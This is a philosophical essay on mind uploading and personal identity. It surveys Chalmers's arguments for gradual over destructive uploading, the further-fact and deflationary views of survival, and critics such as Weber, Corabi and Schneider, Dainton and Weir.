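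Corabi and Schneider also find a jump in gradual uploading, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the isomorph comes into existence. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the procedure. The system goes from 100% biological to 99%, then 98%, and so on. It remains a working isomorph of the original throughout, so if Dave changes location, he does so one neuron at a time.

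Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved the continuity of consciousness, it could do so in two places at once. Chalmers doubts that this would be easy, because a gradual upload has to stay connected to what remains of the brain. A second set of circuits that doesn't affect the brain is only a backup. If both sets affect it, they are most naturally seen as parts of one system. The two sets could perhaps eventually separate into two people, but that would be fission, like slowly splitting the brain of someone who is awake, and uploading adds no new difficulty. Corabi and Schneider considered his answers in 2014 and remained pessimistic about both instant and gradual uploading.

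### Does the route matter?

Wiley and Koene try to supply the optimist's missing argument. They suppose that engineers use the scan to build an artificial brain identical, atom for atom, to the one that instant replacement would have produced. The two results differ only in location. But replacement also involves a move, of perhaps 10 to 100 microns, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the biological one. If Dave can survive a move that small but not a move across the room, there must be either an exact distance at which he stops surviving or a range of distances that produce a blend of Dave and somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd and conclude that distance is irrelevant. They use the same reasoning to show that speed is irrelevant, which makes gradual replacement equivalent to instant replacement and therefore to scanning and copying. On their view,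 Dave must survive all three or none, and they think he survives all three.

They deny that this is the fallacy about heaps, because everyone agrees that a mound of sand differs from a single grain, but whether the two ends of their series differ is in dispute. They then appeal to simplicity and assume there is no difference until someone finds one. That is a reasonable default, but it leaves the argument open to anyone who can point to a relevant difference. They also add up the tiny shifts of billions of neurons to get a total of hundreds of kilometers, which proves little because each neuron still moves only a tiny distance.

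Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that there is a relevant difference, which lies in immanent causation. This is when an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A rock is round today largely because it was round yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone put the original matter back in the same arrangement, Weber thinks the result would be a replica, because the old statue's states wouldn't have caused the new one's in the right way.

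Weber uses a model to explain why speed matters. An object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old once it has been in place for three units of time. The degree of immanent causation is the share of the parts producing the next state that are old. Replacing one part per unit of time leaves three new parts at the tenth unit, so the degree is 97%. At five parts per unit it is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. If all the parts are replaced at once, it is zero. Dave's 100-month procedure matches the slowest case if the unit is a month. Scanning and copying also has a very low degree, so Weber concludes that the same brain persists through gradual uploading, while the other methods destroy it and substitute another.

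In this model, the share of new parts is the time a part takes to settle in divided by the length of the procedure. Weber assumes that settling in takes some time but doesn't say how much. If a chip became part of the brain after one second, uploading over a single day would keep the share of old parts above 99.99%. If it took a year, a two-year procedure would leave half the parts new. A critic could also ask what a new chip lacks, since it does the neuron's job perfectly from the start. Weber answers that it hasn't yet played an active part in the brain's working.

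Weber accepts that some procedures would fall in a gray area, with no definite fact about whether the person survived. We already accept this for other things. A tree would survive having its cells replaced slowly but not having them all replaced in an instant, though nobody can name the speed that divides the two. Weber suggests that we resist the idea in our own case because we imagine the future from the inside, and we can't imagine a borderline case of having an experience.

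This is a good answer to Wiley and Koene, whose argument works only if it is unreasonable to treat the procedures differently. It is less effective against someone who thinks people can survive uploading by scanning. Dave's brain does help cause DigiDave's memories, though through a scanner, and many psychological theorists think that is enough. Weber's argument assumes that a person survives only if their "mental hardware" continues, which these theorists deny. Weber aims only to show that preferring gradual uploading is rational.

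### Frozen brains and old records

If a frozen brain is later revived, Chalmers thinks the original person would naturally count as surviving, and gradual uploading could follow. If technicians instead build an upload without reviving the brain, whether the original person survives depends on one's view of ordinary destructive and nondestructive uploading. Technicians might also make a series of uploads with better and better scanners and finally revive the brain. An optimist about uploading could treat this as fission, while a pessimist would say that only the revived person is the original. The case is harder for closest-continuer theorists, because an upload might seem to be the closest continuer for decades before the brain was revived. For someone unsure which theory is right, the cautious choice is to wait until the brain can be revived and then upload gradually.

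Reconstructive uploading needs no preserved brain. If a superintelligence rebuilt a functional isomorph of Einstein from records, an optimist would compare the result to Einstein waking from a long coma, and a pessimist would call it a copy at best. Chalmers points out that reconstruction from brain scans is much like ordinary uploading with a delay. Someone who thinks a person survives nondestructive uploading through fission should therefore say that Einstein survives. A closest-continuer theorist can say the same, since the original Einstein is gone. Someone who rejects both views will think Einstein stays dead.

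Chalmers thinks much the same options apply to reconstruction from other records, but this seems hasty. A builder with only letters and film would have to guess at most of Einstein's private memories. Even correct guesses wouldn't be memories caused by Einstein's own experiences, and psychological theories of identity usually require that causal connection. Our successors also might not bother to reconstruct everyone. Chalmers's own strategy is to write about uploading in the hope that they will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

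In the 2010 paper, Chalmers also worries that a reconstruction of him would equally be a reconstruction of an exact twin. Knowing whose records were used doesn't settle who would wake up. It settles only whom the records are of, just as a photograph of one twin is a photograph of that twin even if a photograph of the other would have looked exactly the same. If the twin is a problem for reconstruction, he is also a problem for ordinary destructive uploading, which works from a scan too. Gradual uploading avoids the problem because the new parts connect to one particular brain from the start.

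## Is there a deep fact about survival, and did Chalmers's answer change by Reality+?

Anyone who argues about whether DigiDave is Dave assumes that the question has an answer. In 2010, Chalmers was undecided about whether it does, and he weighed the further-fact view against the deflationary view.

### The further-fact view

According to the further-fact view, we could know the complete physical state of Dave's brain before the scan and of the computer afterward, how one led to the other, and what Dave and DigiDave were experiencing at each moment, and still not know whether Dave had survived. Everything we knew would be equally consistent with Dave waking up as DigiDave and with Dave being gone and somebody new waking up with his memories. On this view, there is still a fact about which will happen, and Dave would want to know it.

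Chalmers mostly treats this as a claim about knowledge, so a materialist could accept it. On a stronger version, reality includes something more, such as a nonphysical self that either ends up in the computer or doesn't. Accepting either version leaves open when people survive. Someone who believes in such a self could hold that it always goes where the memories go, or that it always stays with the living brain, but couldn't work out which is true from the physical and mental facts alone.

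Parfit rejected the view, partly because he thought it required selves that exist separately from brains and bodies, and he found such selves scientifically implausible. Chalmers replies that Parfit seems to accept further facts about consciousness, and that further facts about the self would be no harder to fit into science. Parfit also argued against the view using cases in which survival seems partial or seems to branch. Chalmers thinks those arguments work only if a separate self must survive completely or not at all, and he sees no reason why it must.

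### The deflationary view

On the deflationary view, someone who knew all the physical and mental facts about Dave and DigiDave would have nothing left to find out. On this view, we don't have what Chalmers calls Edenic survival, the absolute persistence of a self that people believe in and that might have existed in the Garden of Eden. We have biological, causal and psychological connections to our later selves, and no single one of them is "the" relation of survival. Each gives us some reason to care about the person who wakes up tomorrow. Parfit picked out one kind of psychological and causal continuity as the kind that matters, but Chalmers doesn't see why it should be special if there is no Edenic survival.

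Chalmers prefers to say that we survive the night in various non-Edenic ways, and that this is enough for the future to matter, though one could also conclude that nobody survives it. On his view, uploading is a lot like waking up, because both preserve memories and a causal link to the earlier person, and neither involves Edenic survival. Uploading lacks the biological connection, which may have some value, but Chalmers thinks the loss is small at worst.

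Chalmers believes in further facts about consciousness, and he grants that this belief goes naturally with a belief in further facts about survival. But he says that only consciousness is a datum, because we are certain that we are conscious but not that we persist in the Edenic sense. This seems right, since a new subject who replaced Dave overnight and had all his memories would feel exactly as Dave expected to feel in the morning. Chalmers also has some sympathy for the idea that a self persists through a single stream of consciousness and ends when the stream does, though he doesn't endorse it.

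### Why gradual uploading comes out ahead

Chalmers reached these verdicts in 2010:

| If this view is true | Gradual uploading | Destructive uploading | Reconstructive uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further-fact | Plausibly enough for survival | Unclear | Unclear |
| Deflationary | Close to as good as ordinary survival | Reasonably close to as good | Reasonably close to as good |

(In the table, "destructive uploading" means scanning the brain or replacing it all at once. Gradual uploading destroys the brain too, but slowly.)

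Someone who can't tell which view is true can still choose a method, because gradual uploading does at least as well as the others whichever is true. A good gradual upload has the memories, character and causal history that a scanned upload would have, and it can also have an unbroken stream of consciousness. Both methods therefore provide what survival requires if memories and causal history are enough, but only the gradual method does if an unbroken stream is also needed.

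The table compares ways of uploading. It gives no reason to leave a healthy brain, since ordinary life does at least as well as gradual uploading in both rows. The comparison becomes relevant when the brain is failing.

The two views also differ about cases in which a stream of consciousness splits. Chalmers thinks that, on the further-fact view, the person can reasonably count as surviving in both branches. On the deflationary view, survival depends on what we value. Our present values may favor BioDave because he has the original body, but Chalmers allows that people might one day revise those values and count DigiDave equally.

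### Dainton, Blackmore and the 2012 reply

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that once we specify a continuous stream of consciousness, there is plausibly no open question left about survival. Barry Dainton, who defends a theory of identity built on such streams, saw a tension here, because if continuity guarantees identity, there seems to be no room for either a further fact about survival or a deflationary view of it.

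Chalmers answered that the further-fact view is about what we can work out from people's states at particular times. Facts about a stream aren't included, because a stream runs over time, so his claims are consistent. But he also weakened what he had said about streams, suggesting that continuity could be our best guide to identity and still be fallible. Perhaps one nonphysical self could leave a stream partway through and another take over, with no break in the experience. Describing this case requires a notion of continuity that doesn't assume a single subject. Chalmers thinks we can have one, modeled on Parfit's "q-memory", which is memory without the assumption that the person remembering had the original experience.

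Sleep raises a similar problem. Dainton says a person's states before and after sleep belong together if they *would* have been part of one stream had the person stayed conscious in between. Chalmers wasn't convinced that this settles the question, because it seemed consistent to him that a stream could contain one subject if nothing interrupts it and two if something does.

These concessions affect the top left of the table. An unbroken stream now ensures survival only if selves happen to follow streams, perhaps because of a law of nature. Chalmers still concluded that gradual uploading would do at least as well as destructive uploading, and quite possibly better. On Dainton's theory, a person doesn't survive destructive uploading, because it doesn't preserve even the potential for a continuing stream. Chalmers could conceive of surviving it but was far from sure that this is possible under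 the laws of nature, and he doubted that philosophers or scientists could easily find out.

By then he also described himself as "a little skeptical about Edenic survival and somewhat more sympathetic to deflationary views". He distinguished a moderate deflationary view, on which our connections to later selves give us some reason to care about them, from an extreme one, on which they give us no reason for the special concern people have for their own futures. On the extreme view, we simply care about some connections and not others. Susan Blackmore had defended something like this view in her response, and Chalmers found it more consistent than the moderate view, though also more counterintuitive. He argued that we ordinarily care about memory and continuity because we take them as signs of Edenic survival. If there is no Edenic survival, they can't be signs of it, and it's hard to see why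 they should still matter in the same way.

To the extent that he accepted the deflationary view, Chalmers was inclined to think that special concern for one's own future is irrational or "at best arational" (neither supported nor opposed by reasons). People could still have other reasons to care about their later selves, such as wanting someone to finish their projects. He also admitted that he found the special concern impossible to give up.

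This is a bigger change than his mild wording suggests. In 2010 he thought continuity of consciousness might provide much of "the right sort of value" even without Edenic survival. On the extreme view, continuity has no such value of its own. Uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival if we came to care about our uploads as we do about our future biological selves, and it wouldn't be a mistake if we never did.

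### The 2022 interview

Chalmers discussed personal identity in a podcast interview in January 2022, the month *Reality+* came out (Future of Life Institute, *David Chalmers on Reality+*, 2022). He was "somewhat sympathetic" to Parfit's deflationary view and thought that personal identity might be an Edenic concept. He suggested that there may be only different people at different times, connected by memory and other psychological relations. He compared this to Buddhist views that there is no self, and added that he was "very unsure about all of these matters".

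The interviewer then asked Chalmers how he would upload himself. He said he would replace his neurons gradually, one at a time or perhaps ten at a time, and would like to be awake and watching. If technicians did it all at once, he said, "I'd worry that I'd be gone," though he didn't claim to know that he would be.

The worry is odd if the deflationary view is true, because then nobody has the kind of persistence that Chalmers is afraid of losing, and a destructive scan would be about as alarming as a night's sleep. Chalmers seems to accept this consequence for other people. When the interviewer asked whether Buddhists who had realized there is no self would be more willing to upload, he said, "I would think so and I would hope so."

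But he is unsure of the deflationary view, and much more is at stake if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he is 90% confident of it and thinks that, if it is false, a destructive scan has an even chance of ending him. He then faces a 5% risk of being gone in the fullest sense. If gradual uploading is available, he gives up little by choosing it to avoid that risk. Even someone strongly inclined toward deflation should choose it, so Chalmers's choice doesn't show that he had moved back toward the further-fact view. This reading fits his statement that he wanted to be "as safe as possible" and was therefore relying on the strongest sufficient condition he could find. He also hedged about consciousness, recommending that some people always remain biological in case uploads turn out to have no experiences.

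His 2012 reply suggests another explanation, that the fear isn't based on a belief. Someone can be convinced that a glass floor is solid and still not want to step on it. Both explanations could be true of the same person, but only hedging gives them a reason to choose the gradual method. The fear alone gives them at most a preference, which a deflationist needn't regard as mistaken.

Chalmers also told the Future of Life Institute that people's attitudes might depend on which technology comes first. People will tend to treat uploads as different people if the first uploads leave the originals alive, and will be more inclined to see them as the same people if the first uploads destroy the originals. If the further-fact view is true, these attitudes could be badly wrong. On the extreme deflationary view, there is no deeper fact that could make them wrong, so the order in which the technologies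 arrive could help determine whether uploading is as good as ordinary survival.

Chalmers thought uploading might not be very far off. He put the average expected wait for human-level AI at about 50 years, and said uploads would be "around the corner" after that, because such AI would lead to superintelligence, which could develop the technology without much difficulty. These estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI.

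### What *Reality+* adds

The remarks about Parfit, the fear of being gone and the timetable come from the interview. The book's main theses concern whether virtual things are real, whether we can know that we aren't in a simulation, whether life in a virtual world can be good, and whether artificial minds are genuine minds. None of these is a thesis about personal identity, but several affect what kind of life an upload could expect.

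In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) compares moving to a virtual world to emigrating, and expects that the reasonable decision will often be to go. He argues for this in Chapter 17 by imagining life on a newly terraformed planet, one that engineers have made habitable. *Précis of Reality+* argues that life in a virtual world about as complex as ours would be roughly as valuable as ordinary life, because both would be roughly as valuable as life on that planet.

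If the argument works, an upload needn't be living in a fake world. People who enter a virtual world through a headset keep their brains, so nobody doubts that they are the ones enjoying it. But this remains in doubt for an upload, because DigiDave could have an excellent life in a virtual world without being Dave.

In Chapter 18 Chalmers argues that simulated beings can matter morally about as much as humans do. They must be conscious, which rules out zombies, but they don't need emotions. He thinks "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure or distress, have full moral status. Whether DigiDave has moral status therefore doesn't depend on whether he is Dave. If uploading Dave produced a new person, it would have failed to save Dave, but the technicians would still have a moral reason not to delete that person and try again.

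In Chapter 23, Chalmers returns to Eden to discuss color and space. We naturally think of red as a simple quality spread over an apple's surface, but science gives us no reason to believe in such a quality. Chalmers says we then came to understand colors by the roles they play, such as causing certain experiences. We treat space similarly. The kind of space we intuitively imagine may not exist, but something does what we need space to do. This helps him argue that things in a simulation are real, since a simulation's lack of Edenic space is no great objection if the ordinary world lacks it too.

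Chalmers had already drawn the parallel with survival in 2012. Completing it would mean defining survival as whatever plays the role of survival. That definition works well enough in ordinary life, where one body, one set of memories and one waking stream of consciousness usually go together. Uploading separates them, and the role doesn't determine which of them survival depends on. We can give up Edenic red without caring any less about the color of a painting, but Chalmers thinks that giving up Edenic survival may remove our reason for a special concern about our own futures.

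### A later remark about digital minds

In 2025 Chalmers took up the identity of a different kind of digital mind. In the abstract for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he proposes that when we talk to a chatbot, we are talking to a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory. Different machines may handle successive steps of a conversation, and each receives the record of what came before. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), Chalmers's paper of the same title as the talk doesn't try to settle the dispute between physical and psychological views of identity, but he says his sympathies lie with the psychological view "in both the human case and the AI case".

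That is close to his position in 2010. But if a conscious AI could persist while its memories passed from one machine to another, it is harder to say that Dave couldn't persist when a scanner passes his memories to a computer. Chalmers doesn't draw this conclusion in the passages that Congdon quotes. Congdon also objects that a thread may have little psychological unity, since a user can tell a chatbot to behave as a code interpreter and abruptly change what seemed to be its beliefs and aims. A good upload would keep far more of Dave's psychology than a conversation record keeps of anyone's, so the objection mainly affects the account of chatbots.

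### A dilemma for transhumanists

Transhumanists hope that technology will let people live indefinitely as radically enhanced "posthumans", for example by uploading. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that their reason for wanting this conflicts with their reason for thinking it possible. They want to become posthuman to escape death and enjoy what comes next, which makes sense only if survival is a deep fact. But they think this is possible because they believe a person is just a pattern of memories and dispositions that a computer could continue, which would mean there is no deep fact about survival.

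Weir relies on Parfit's reasons for thinking that shallow survival isn't important. If identity is a matter of degree, someone has to choose how much continuity is enough, and nothing important should depend on an arbitrary choice. The second reason is branching. If a single upload of Dave would be Dave, making a second would mean that neither is, yet the existence of an extra copy can hardly be as bad as death.

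The philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks this reasoning is backwards. In his example, someone who values cubes and learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces should start valuing those solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir answers that someone who prizes amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably stop prizing it after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Chalmers's 2012 argument for the extreme view puts him on Weir's side, since he thinks we value continuity mainly for something it doesn't provide.

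A transhumanist might accept the deep fact and use Chalmers's argument for gradual uploading to show that people would survive anyway. Weir, who cites the 2014 chapter, finds this unpersuasive. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers can answer that a Lego brain wouldn't be conscious, whereas Weir grants for the sake of argument that the silicon one would be. That difference is relevant, but it means that the small size of the steps proves little and the argument depends mostly on the stream of consciousness.

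Weir, following Corabi and Schneider, also objects to Chalmers's appeal to a continuous stream of consciousness. If "continuous" means that the same person is present throughout, Chalmers hasn't shown that the stream is continuous. If it means only that there is experience at every moment and no noticeable break, a new person might have taken over at some point. Chalmers more or less conceded this possibility in 2012. He can reply that this might happen to anyone on an ordinary afternoon, and that we don't worry about it. But someone who believes there is a deep fact about survival may reasonably worry more when chips are replacing neurons.

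Chalmers could reply that he never needed both halves of the transhumanist case to rest on one view. If there is a deep fact about survival, he has good reason to want to survive, and gradual uploading gives him a decent chance. If there isn't, neither uploading nor staying as he is can give him Edenic survival. Weir says he would see no appeal in leaving behind digital replicas that weren't really him, and would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. But on the deflationary view, the man who gets out of Weir's bed tomorrow isn't him in that deep sense either. If Weir still cares about that man, he can't dismiss an upload merely because it isn't him in that sense.

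The reply shows only that a deflationist's interest in uploading can be as reasonable as an interest in next week. On the extreme view that Chalmers favored in 2012, there is little reason for either interest, and someone who cares about their biological future but not about an upload isn't making a mistake. Chalmers could fall back on the moderate view, on which continuity does give us reasons to care, but Weir also argues that people who value continuity should prefer changes that preserve as much of it as possible. That favors a faithful upload, but it counts against rebuilding the upload's mind afterward, even one component at a time, and the reason Chalmers gave for uploading was to become superintelligent.
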